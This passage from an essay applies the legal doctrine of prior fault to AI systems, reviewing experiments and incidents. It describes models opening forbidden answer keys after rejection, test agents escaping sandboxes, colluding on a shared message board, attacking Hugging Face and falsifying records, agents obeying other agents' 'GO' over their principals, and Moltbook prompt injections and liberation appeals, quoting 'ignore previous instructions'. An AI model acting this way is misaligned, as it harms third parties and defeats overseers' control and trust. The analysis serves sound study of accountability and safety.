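The third condition is that the input changes later conduct, and here the effect is much smaller. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* paired unsafe requests with euphoric images as a reward, dysphoric images as a threat, or neutral images for comparison. Models complied most often with euphoric images and least often with dysphoric ones, but the differences were usually no more than 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. Safety training may have limited the effect by taking priority over the models' other preferences.

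Gioino describes the same finding as showing that models that had been exposed to euphorics and were promised more were more willing to comply with requests they normally refuse. If so, their conduct resembles that of someone who steals to pay for his next dose, or who takes a bribe. Criminal law sometimes excuses people who give in to threats, but hardly ever people who give in to offers. A court can convict a thief who was sober when he stole without any doctrine of prior fault, because he knew what he was doing and has no excuse for the court to block.

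Ability tests support this comparison. Euphorics caused no meaningful drop in performance on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, following instructions and writing code, whereas a man as drunk as Daviault could not have passed an exam.

These tests do not measure restraint, though. The drug in Barry Kingston's drink weakened his inhibitions, but he might still have done well on a mathematics test. An input could similarly make a model less likely to refuse while leaving its knowledge intact. The researchers could look for such an input by showing a model euphorics, without promising it anything, and then making unsafe requests.

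Euphoric images have little or no effect on models other than the one researchers made them for, so an attacker would have to make new images for each target. Alcohol, by contrast, affects nearly everyone, and its dangers are so well known that courts assume a drinker knew them. A model could have no such general knowledge about an image made for it alone.

### What the preference scores measure

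Critics doubt that these scores measure anything like pleasure or pain. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, sets aside the question of consciousness and asks whether any state inside a model plays the role that pleasant and unpleasant feelings play in people and animals. He accepts that researchers have found internal states that vary systematically with what a model reads. But these states could be preferences, beliefs about what is valuable, or beliefs about how a character feels, like those of an actor who keeps track of his character's pain without being in pain himself.

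Some of the Center's better evidence came from a tool that let models end a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations they rated badly. Williams points out that the correlation was much stronger in some models than in others, and that models may have learned which topics are inappropriate. Judging a topic inappropriate could lead a model both to end the conversation and to report that it was sad. The researchers also did not alter the internal state directly to see whether the model would then end the conversation.

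Williams adds that they did not test the opposite behaviour, in which a model acts to get more of something it rates highly. The repeated-choice test seems to do this, although it used images rather than conversations. His objection that nobody has tested whether models act to change their own internal states is harder to answer. A person who takes a painkiller for a headache changes how he feels without treating the cause. A model that returns to a euphoric image may be pursuing the image or the state it produces. The distinction matters for prior fault because a man who drinks for the taste has a different attitude to his drunkenness from one who drinks to get drunk.

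Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, are more dismissive. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for claims made without concern for whether they are true. They argue that developers shape both the model and the measures of its welfare, so ordinary development decisions can create or remove the evidence. Mistakes in measuring a model's abilities eventually become obvious when people use it, but the researchers see no comparable check on measures of welfare.

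For prior fault, much of this dispute can be left open. A man who hates the taste of whisky and drinks it to fit in still chooses to drink. The relevant question is whether the preference explains what the model does, and there is some evidence about that. Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues in which models chose between tasks they were about to do. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that tracked the model's preferences, and strengthening it could make Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, choose a task it would otherwise have avoided. But removing the pattern left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and the researchers could not produce the effect in a larger Qwen model.

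The possibility that the system is role-playing is harder to deal with. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the system may be "playing a character", representing what a helpful assistant would feel. If the choice belongs to a character, it is unclear who made it at T1.

### Repeated rejection in Gemma

Models also behave worse after inputs they did not cause. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested this by repeatedly rejecting Gemma-3-27B's answers. They define functional welfare more narrowly than the Center does, as welfare-like behaviour that varies with how well a model represents itself as doing relative to its goals.

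The researchers first checked whether rejection increased the model's apparent frustration. In one setting, they rejected the model's responses to ordinary requests four times, and another AI model rated the frustration in the final reply from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.58, compared with 0.33 in matching conversations without rejection. Ratings were higher with rejection in all 12 scenarios. After a neutral message, the apparent frustration fell almost to zero.

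A further experiment used 72 new scenarios to test whether repeated rejection made Gemma more likely to misbehave. Each scenario gave the model up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then an opportunity to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, the model could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open an answer key it had been told not to open, agree with something false, or give up. The rate of misbehaviour was 49 per cent after seven neutral replies and 65 per cent after seven rejections, a difference of 15.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 20.0).

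Almost all of the increase came from the model opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often after rejection. In one reply it wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would use its file-reading tool to get the key.

Gemma resembles someone whose drink was spiked, since it did not choose to have its answers rejected. If anyone was at fault at T1, it was the person who kept rejecting them, or a developer who knew of the susceptibility and did nothing about it. Rejection is also much more ordinary than a hidden instruction, since any user with a hard problem might tell a model several times that its answer is wrong.

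But Gemma also misbehaved in nearly half of the scenarios after neutral replies, which weakens the causal link between rejection and misconduct. If it misbehaves in 65 of 100 scenarios after rejection, only about 16 of those 65 cases can be attributed to the rejection. Similarly, a defendant who would have committed the offence sober has a weak claim that drink caused it.

It is also unclear whether frustration was the cause. After seven rejections, a model has evidence that its legitimate methods have failed, and it may open the key simply as the next method. Two results fit that explanation. Rejection did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors, where it had no forbidden shortcut. And when the researchers strengthened the internal pattern associated with desperation, misbehaviour fell by 4.0 percentage points, about as much as when they strengthened a random pattern. Because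 they strengthened the patterns only slightly, they regard this as weak evidence against a causal role.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity more strongly have produced bigger effects. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which strengthening a pattern for desperation raised the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22 to 72 per cent. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained a small Qwen model to find its way through a maze and identified a pattern that tracked success and failure. Strengthening the success end made the model more likely to comply with requests, and strengthening the failure end made it more likely to refuse. But these experiments bypass the input, which makes them more like brain surgery than a drink, and an agent reading web pages would never meet anything like them.

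### How much depends on wording

Small details of an experiment can produce what looks like a change in a model's character. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience. Each question offers a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The answers give a discount rate, *k*. In the usual formula, a sum *A* after a delay of *D* days is worth *A* / (1 + *kD*) now, so a higher *k* means less patience.

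The models initially showed little preference for immediate rewards, with median discount rates (*k*) between 0.0003 and 0.006. At the highest of these rates, 100 dollars in 100 days is worth about 62 dollars now. When the researchers added wording that put the model under pressure, *k* rose 2.8 times on average, which would reduce the 62 dollars to about 37. Four models accounted for most of the change, and three did not change.

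A second scenario described a difficult situation without mentioning pressure. It raised *k* by a factor of only 1.4, and the increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed answer sheets that gave the same letter to every question. They also found that a model treats a repeated question as a request to answer differently, which is a reason for caution about any experiment that keeps telling a model to try again. Jhaveri and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing rejection with the same number of neutral replies.

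Ren had told Gioino that models discount future money as people do, although he knew of no laboratory that trains them to. The questionnaire results do not contradict him, but they suggest that some of what looks like a trait depends on the question's wording.

### What a model can predict about itself

To be reckless, a model would have to foresee at T1 what it might do at T2. But to do well in the repeated-choice test, a model had to learn which option led to which image, and it could do that without foreseeing how the image would affect its response to an unsafe request.

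There is better evidence that models know something about themselves in general. Jhaveri and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025) and Laine and colleagues (2024) for the claim that larger models are more aware of their own dispositions, and Kadavath and colleagues (2022) for the claim that they can judge fairly well which questions they can answer. But a model that knows its dispositions in normal conditions may not know how it will act in an altered context. Most people can say accurately whether they are violent, but a man who has never been violent sober may still be badly wrong about what he will do when drunk.

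Researchers could test a model's foresight directly by asking it how it would behave after reading a certain text, giving it the text in a separate conversation, and comparing its behavior with its prediction. They would also need to ask about texts that have no effect, because otherwise a model that always predicted misconduct would appear to have foresight.

Many models can explain that certain texts make language models misbehave, because their training data discusses such texts. That ability would not settle whether a model is responsible for its conduct after a jailbreak. It is roughly equivalent to a drinker's knowledge that alcohol makes people aggressive, which is too general for Robinson and Tiffany. A finding of negligence would depend on what a reasonable model should have foreseen, and it is not obvious which models should set that standard.

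An input may also change how a model assesses itself. Williams describes how strengthening the pattern for success in the maze study made models more confident that their own answers were correct, while strengthening the pattern for failure made them less confident. If an ordinary input had the same effect, a model that had read some of it would be a poor judge of whether to read more, much as a drunk person is a poor judge of whether to keep drinking.

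Gemma's misbehaviour was easier to predict from its internal activity than from the conversation. Jhaveri and colleagues measured internal patterns associated with frustration and desperation just before each opportunity to misbehave. An increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with about 31 per cent higher odds of misbehaviour. The frustration that an AI judge saw in the model's words did not predict misbehaviour. So the developer, who can inspect the model's internal activity, may be able to foresee misconduct that the user could not foresee and that the model's own account of itself would not reveal.

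### Models that argue themselves out of their rules

An agent's context includes what it has already written, so it can produce part of the input that changes its conduct. In a small example, Gemma wrote that it had exhausted all logical approaches, which supplied a reason to open the key, and then opened it. Jhaveri and colleagues also cite research in which models drift from their usual character over long conversations and tasks. Lu and colleagues (2026) found that models comply more readily with harmful requests the further they are from that character.

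Case studies by Anthropic cover more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They distinguish *harmful compliance*, where a model carries out a harmful request, from *agentic misalignment*, where it follows a motive of its own against the user's instructions, such as by protecting another model or trying to influence an evaluation. Agentic misalignment may occur without any corrupting input from outside. Case studies can show that such conduct occurs, but not how often it occurs or whether the model's written reasoning caused it.

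To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model, Jhaveri and colleagues took conversations in which Gemma had been rejected seven times, including Gemma's own apologies, and gave the same text to versions of Gemma that they had trained further. They had trained most of these versions on Gemma's own correct solutions to arithmetic problems, narrated in a calm or neutral tone, and some also on reviewing work for errors. All misbehaved less than the original. The susceptibility therefore came partly from the model, and a developer could reduce it.

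| Further training | Change in misbehaviour after rejection (percentage points) | Change in the extra misbehaviour that rejection causes (percentage points) | Repair of errors in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions, with practice at reviewing errors | −18.5 | −3.8 (not significant) | Slightly better |
| Neutral solutions, with practice at reviewing errors | −16.3 | +2.0 (not significant) | About the same |
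| Calm solutions only | −11.7 | +2.6 (not significant) | Slightly worse |
| A joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | Worse |
| Documents that present failure in a better light | −39.1 | −18.7 | Much worse |

The first three kinds of training made Gemma better behaved in general but did not clearly make it less sensitive to rejection. The last two did both but made it worse at repairing mistakes. A developer might reasonably decline a remedy with that side effect, so evidence that a susceptibility can be reduced does not by itself show that leaving it in place was careless. The researchers tested only one model and ran the last two kinds of training only once each.

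Criminal lawyers would seldom need the doctrine of prior fault to hold someone responsible for an offence he talked himself into. If he understands what he is doing at the time of the offence, he is responsible in the ordinary way, and his earlier reasoning is evidence of his intention. The doctrine would matter only if the reasoning left him unable to recognise the rule or to follow it. Gemma's reply about the answer key reads more like a decision to break a rule than an inability to follow it, although a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

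### What the designs leave open

The experiments on euphorics examined choice and misconduct separately. In the repeated-choice test, a model chose the input but had no opportunity to do harm, while in the test with unsafe requests, the researchers chose the images. In an experiment closer to *actio libera in causa*, researchers would tell an agent that a text tends to loosen its restrictions, let it choose whether to read the text, and record both its choice and its later behavior. They would also offer an equally attractive text with no such effect, because an agent that chose both equally often was probably not looking for the loosening. Agents that sought out "digital drugs" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would raise the same question about their aim.

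Without such a comparison, a preference for a stimulus is weak evidence of fault for later misconduct. The Qwen models returned to the euphoric images, but a person can return to a bar every evening with no idea that he will one day hurt someone there.

A further difficulty is that Ren and his colleagues created the preference themselves, using a particular model's responses to adjust each image until that model preferred it. A person who did this to somebody else, and then left the result where they would find it, would look more like the blackmailer who drugged Kingston than like a barman. The model's choice was real in the sense that it had three other options, but the researchers had arranged for it to prefer one of the four.

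The choice could still have been the model's own. Training produces all of a model's preferences, including its reluctance to help with a crime, and people do not choose most of their tastes either. But someone designed the euphoric images to exploit one model's responses, whereas a preference for creative work over tedious tasks shows up across many kinds of conversation that nobody designed to produce it. A model that sought out a corrupting text because of a more general preference like this would be a better candidate for having chosen it.

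## Incidents with AI systems and what their makers knew beforehand

The experiments on euphorics never followed one agent from choosing a corrupting text to misbehaving because of it. Records of AI systems in use might include such a case. They also contain evidence of what the people who built and ran the systems knew before anything went wrong, which an experiment cannot provide.

### Moltbook and its "digital drugs"

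Moltbook is a discussion forum, similar to Reddit, where in theory AI agents write the posts and people can only watch. It opened on 28 January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use the files, programs and online accounts on its owner's computer.

Within days, some accounts were offering other agents "digital drugs". The Conversation's *Moltbook* (2026) describes these as prompt injections. According to Tom's Guide's *From praising us to planning our downfall*, they looked like helpful content but were meant to overwrite the instructions of the agent reading them and change its core behaviour.

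Fortune (2026) pointed out in Moltbook's first week that security researchers had documented prompt injection well before the site opened. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports security researcher Simon Willison's warning that agents like those on Moltbook combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An owner who knew this could foresee that a hostile post might make the agent act against him.

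Some accounts on Moltbook also warned other agents more specifically that the "drugs" were only prompts for overwriting instructions, and that taking them could lead an agent to ignore its safety guidelines or leak sensitive data. An agent that read that warning and then opened one of the prompts would have had better grounds for foreseeing the effect than any model in the euphorics experiments. But the reports on digital drugs do not identify any agent that did both.

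It was usually the owner who decided to expose an agent to Moltbook. Matt Schlicht, the site's founder, said in an interview quoted in BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* that a bot would most likely hear of Moltbook from its human. The security company Irregular explains in *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* that signing up added an item to the agent's checklist telling it to fetch the latest posts and respond to them, typically every 30 minutes to four hours. An agent on that schedule read Moltbook because it was instructed to, much as an employee opens letters because that is his job.

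The agent could also edit the checklist. If it copied a malicious post there, it would read the same instruction again at every later check and treat it as coming from its owner. The copying would be the agent's own act at T1. However, Irregular describes this as a risk, not as something anyone observed.

The best known account of an agent taking a digital drug also involves an owner. Tangermann's *Bots on Moltbook Are Selling Each Prompt Injection "Drugs" to Get "High"* quotes an agent that reported "actual cognitive shifts" after its human had set up a "drug store" for it. The agent wrote that old logs and current messages in its context had all become equally vivid. If the post is true, the owner supplied the drugs. The post is also the only evidence of their effect, because nobody compared the agent's behavior before and after. Language models have learned from many human descriptions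 of psychedelic experiences, so one could have written this post even if the prompt had changed nothing.

### How often agents met injections

In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026), researchers in Norway, found instructions aimed at AI readers in 506 Moltbook posts from the first 72 hours. A typical instruction was for any agent reading the post to upvote it and follow a particular account. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of posts and comments for several kinds of attack and classed 3.7 per cent of the attacks they found as prompt injection. A student paper, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, reports a much higher figure.

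| Study | Material | Share containing prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | 2.6 per cent |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | About 0.1 per cent |
| *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* | An extended collection of items | 10.07 per cent |

The highest rate is more than 80 times the lowest, mainly because there is no agreed way to count. In a separate scan, Zhang and colleagues found 5,105 attempts at manipulation, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Counting those would raise their rate to about 1 per cent. Their main example of a prompt injection is a post that describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes code for exploiting it. The post is not a hidden instruction in the usual sense.

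The disagreement over the rate makes little difference to foreseeability, because even at the lowest rate an agent that read 25 new items every half hour would encounter one or two injections a day. Its owner could be almost certain that it would eventually encounter one, but not that it would follow the injected instructions.

### Whether appeals to liberation worked

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most effective attacks on Moltbook were appeals to an agent's freedom, not injections. One post, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", encouraged agents to question and break their safety guidelines. It scored 719,000 and drew 3,457 comments. The four highest-scoring posts on the site were all of this general kind, which the researchers call social engineering.

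This evidence reflects popularity more than effect. Social engineering made up 31.9 per cent of the attacks the researchers detected, but this counts attempts by people or agents, whether or not they succeeded. The scores are also suspect, because the top two posts each had about 730,000 points, roughly 27 times the number of agents in the data, and the voting flaw let a user send 50 votes at once.

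The replies to attack posts are more informative. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9 per cent of them as compliant and 7.5 per cent as defensive, while 17.0 per cent treated the attack as an interesting philosophical question. They suggest that the training that makes agents thoughtful also makes them vulnerable. But an agent that discusses whether it should be free has not yet broken a rule, and an agent may write a compliant reply without acting on it.

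The two methods also overlap. Riegler and Gautam describe an account that combined an appeal to liberation with an injection. It told other agents that their hesitation was "trained compliance" and not their own judgement, then gave them a command that would make them follow the account.

The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* describes stronger evidence from two researchers at the security company Zenity Labs. In a laboratory version of the site, agents built on GPT-5.2 and two Claude models largely ignored simple injections but responded readily to posts that told a story, such as one about an audit of the agent network. The researchers then posted links on the real site to a page they controlled, which received more than 1,000 separate agent connections within a week.

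This test at least recorded what agents did and not just what they said. But the page was harmless and agents open links all the time, so the test does not show that the posts made them abandon a standard they otherwise kept. The successful posts were also about how agents are configured, not about breaking free. They support the broader claim that a persuasive text can be more effective than a crude command.

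### Who was behind the posts

All of this assumes that agents wrote the posts and made their own decisions about them, but *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, casts doubt on that. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents each. People could post while pretending to be agents, and anyone who found an exposed key could read and change the whole database. Some people have since said they wrote some of the most alarming posts themselves, according to Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it's worrying experts*.

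The number of owners does not prove that people wrote the posts, since one person can run dozens of agents. But Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people were directing many of the agents. They also found signs of coordination in 13.7 per cent of the agents, such as identical posts or names that differed only by a number.

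People also seem to have been responsible for much of the manipulation. Michael Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour". SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports that the security company Permiso also found agents with instructions to attack others.

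Later summaries have overstated the evidence. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) attributes most of the prompt injections to one malicious actor. In Riegler and Gautam's data, that account wrote 17 of 28 comments containing commands and 18 of 21 comments that matched patterns of manipulation. These numbers are small, and they don't include the 506 posts, where a different account wrote the most, 60. The abstract of the *Risk Assessment Report* calls the techniques "both effective and scalable", but the researchers counted attempts and did not measure whether any agent obeyed.

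Moltbook therefore provides good evidence that owners exposed their agents to a known danger, but very little that any agent chose a corrupting text for itself.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI summarized the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and published a longer technical report on the same day. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

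The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. To measure the models' full abilities, it switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. The agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other, but they shared access to an internal service for installing software.

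Agents had already misused that service in May, during training. On 12 May one of them needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the notes and added their own, until the service had become a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions on which staff saw some of this behaviour before the attack:

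- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July.

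OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or how significant it was. Other employees had seen it in May and June. A court can ask what one drinker knew when he ordered another glass, but at OpenAI different employees each knew part of what made the danger foreseeable.

It is also unclear how specific their foresight was. By 5 July, OpenAI had good reason to expect that its agents would try to get around their restrictions again, but nobody is on record predicting that they would attack another company. Fischer and Tognazzini would probably accept the general expectation as sufficient, as they did in Jeff's case. Tiffany would ask whether an attack on outsiders was itself foreseeable. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's exposed credentials to create content on Hugging Face. Anyone who knew about this could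 more easily have foreseen such an attack. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May incident to the July attack.

The company's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary says they "should have" triggered one. The summary's wording comes close to admitting a failure of care, whereas the report's means only that an earlier response was possible.

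OpenAI's training may have made the problem worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Aristotle's slack man made himself careless by the way he lived, whereas here the developer may have helped to cause the susceptibility. But OpenAI identified the pattern only when it reviewed the training afterwards, so its part in causing the susceptibility doesn't show that it knew about it.

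### How the agents came to join the attack

OpenAI set the tasks and the conditions, and the agents produced the messages that influenced other agents. No outsider planted a corrupting input. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

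The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which studies what AI systems can do, investigated with a member of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the rebuilt message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

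Agents often found the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, so they had a larger role at T1 than Gemma did when researchers kept rejecting its answers. But they were looking for help with the task, and there is no sign that they were trying to change their own standards. They are more like a man who falls in with criminals while trying to pay a debt than one who drinks to lose his inhibitions.

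The messages clearly influenced some of the agents. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. It was right to require authorisation, but it accepted another agent's word in place of OpenAI's, which is the same mistake agents make in prompt injection.

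Other agents read the board and refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and another refused because it had nothing to do with the task. Agents with access to the same board behaved differently, so the messages did not make misconduct unavoidable. METR also quotes agents that recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks but joined anyway. A person who reasoned like that would be responsible in the ordinary way.

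METR and OpenAI give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempt to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answer but believed the scorer would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the attack gained them nothing.

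By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July. The company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI has since isolated the research model and strengthened its sandboxes. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

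### How far the Hugging Face record can be trusted

This incident is much better documented than Moltbook because investigators had the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

The evidence is weakest on what warnings OpenAI had, which matters most for prior fault. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events in training or how OpenAI had investigated and responded. Almost all the evidence of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. The company has an obvious interest in presenting itself well, although its account includes several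 facts that embarrass it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted, these cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also says that criticising a company that had given it access might make other companies less willing to do the same. METR says this affected some of its drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

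Even the transcripts are imperfect. The agents looked for ways to falsify their records because they thought the scorer would read them, and succeeded in parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR also had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

Three warnings in six weeks also look more damning to a reader who knows that an attack followed. Judging whether the staff on call were careless on 27 June would require knowing how many similar alerts they received that summer and how many came to nothing. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack calls for the same caution, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation specifically to recognise the behaviour involved. Such behaviour may be easy to detect once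 the monitors' designers know what to look for.

Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list cannot show how common this behaviour is, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. But each incident makes it harder for other developers to say they could not have foreseen a similar one.

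### Long conversations and the death of Adam Raine

On 26 August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation continues. This can happen without an attacker or even a hostile message. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

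On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California. Adam was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and came to confide in it. His parents allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note.

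They also claim that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations carried on, and that the company had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he was using. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that before Adam died, OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about suicide.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 response, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms. The two sides therefore disagree even about who caused the safeguards to fail. On his parents' account, a vulnerable boy used the product much as OpenAI intended, while on OpenAI's account he was partly responsible for the condition in which its safeguards failed.

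The complaint is evidence only of what Adam's parents allege. Each side has also chosen which parts of a very long record to quote. OpenAI's statement about long conversations is more reliable because it counts against the company's interests, but it came four months after his death. The company wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", without giving a date. The statement therefore shows that OpenAI knew of the weakness by August 2025, but does not establish whether it knew in April. From August onwards, the company could no longer claim that such a failure was unforeseeable.

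If the allegation is true, OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of messages as dangerous, but employees may not have read any of them. It is doubtful whether an automatic score that nobody looks at amounts to the awareness that recklessness requires. Failing to have anyone check the scores could still be negligent.

### A weakness that may never go away

Developers and governments have been just as open about prompt injection. In December 2025, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that it may never be possible to prevent such attacks completely. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone slips commands into the data that a website sends to its database. Engineers can stop this by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as text and has no dependable way to separate them.

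OpenAI made a similar admission that month about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection*, it compared prompt injection to scams and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

If nobody can remove the weakness, any fault would have to lie in what people do despite knowing about it, as Decina's did. An owner who gives an agent his passwords and sends it to read strangers' posts every half hour has made a choice like Decina's, and so has a developer that encourages him to.

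Some developers also publish figures on how often attacks on their models succeed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. In the card, Anthropic reported that a single prompt injection succeeded about 5 per cent of the time in one set of tests. An attacker succeeded in about a third of cases with ten attempts, and in more than 60 per cent with a hundred.

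If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The measured rate was lower, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others. A developer with these results can foresee that a persistent attacker will often succeed.

Anthropic put the rate of successful attacks on a browser agent with additional safeguards at about 1 per cent and said this was still a meaningful risk. These figures are evidence of what the company knew in late 2025, not of how well its current models resist attack, because it has since released newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

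Results also depend heavily on the software around the model. The Decoder reports that in an early 2026 test, OpenClaw scored 39 out of 100 for security with Claude Opus 4.5, 4 with OpenAI's Codex 5.1 Max and 2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With Gemini, 91 per cent of injection attacks succeeded. The attacks and scoring differed from Anthropic's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, an owner who had seen only Anthropic's 1 per cent figure could have badly underestimated the danger of running the same model in OpenClaw with access to all his accounts. Anthropic had measured the risk in a product with its own safeguards, while the owner had chosen the software and permissions himself.

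## Whether an AI agent or its maker can carry prior fault

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an AI agent to find out why her accounting software keeps crashing, and gives it access to her files and email. The software company's help pages do not have the answer. A web search turns up an anonymous forum that might have it, and a security company's warning that people have been hiding instructions for AI agents in the forum's posts. The agent opens the forum anyway (T1). According to one post, the repair requires sending the firm's customer list to an outside address, and the agent sends it (T2).

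At T2 the agent has something like an excuse, because it has mistaken a stranger's instruction for part of its owner's task. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy asked whether a program affected by a virus could claim a defence similar to coercion or intoxication. *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Giannini) asks whether a system could plead insanity if someone had tampered with its training data, for example to make it classify any picture containing a small white box as a picture of a dog.

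In both examples, the system does nothing to bring about its corruption. But the agent in the forum case had a warning and went ahead, so a court that accepted its excuse would also have to consider whether the agent had forfeited it. This would mean extending prior fault to software by analogy.

### Who chose the forum and who knew about it

Leaving aside whether software can be a responsible agent, the case meets the other three conditions fairly well. The agent had a real choice at T1, because it could have asked the owner first or read the forum in a separate session without access to her files. The danger was foreseeable in some detail, since the warning named the forum and the method of attack. And the leak was the kind of harm that made opening the forum unwise.

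Foresight is the least certain of the three. The warning was in the agent's context, but a model can give almost no weight to a sentence there. If the agent mentioned the warning in its written reasoning and dismissed it, that would look like recklessness. If it never mentioned the warning, it would be more like the woman who took sleeping pills without looking at the leaflet.

Small changes to the story shift the earlier fault from one party to another.

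| Who chose the forum | Who knew of the danger | Who would be at fault at T1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent | The agent, if it can be at fault at all |
| The agent | The owner, who did not pass on the warning | The owner |
| The owner | The owner | The owner |
| The owner | The agent, which did not mention it | The agent, if it can be at fault, and the owner if she should have checked |
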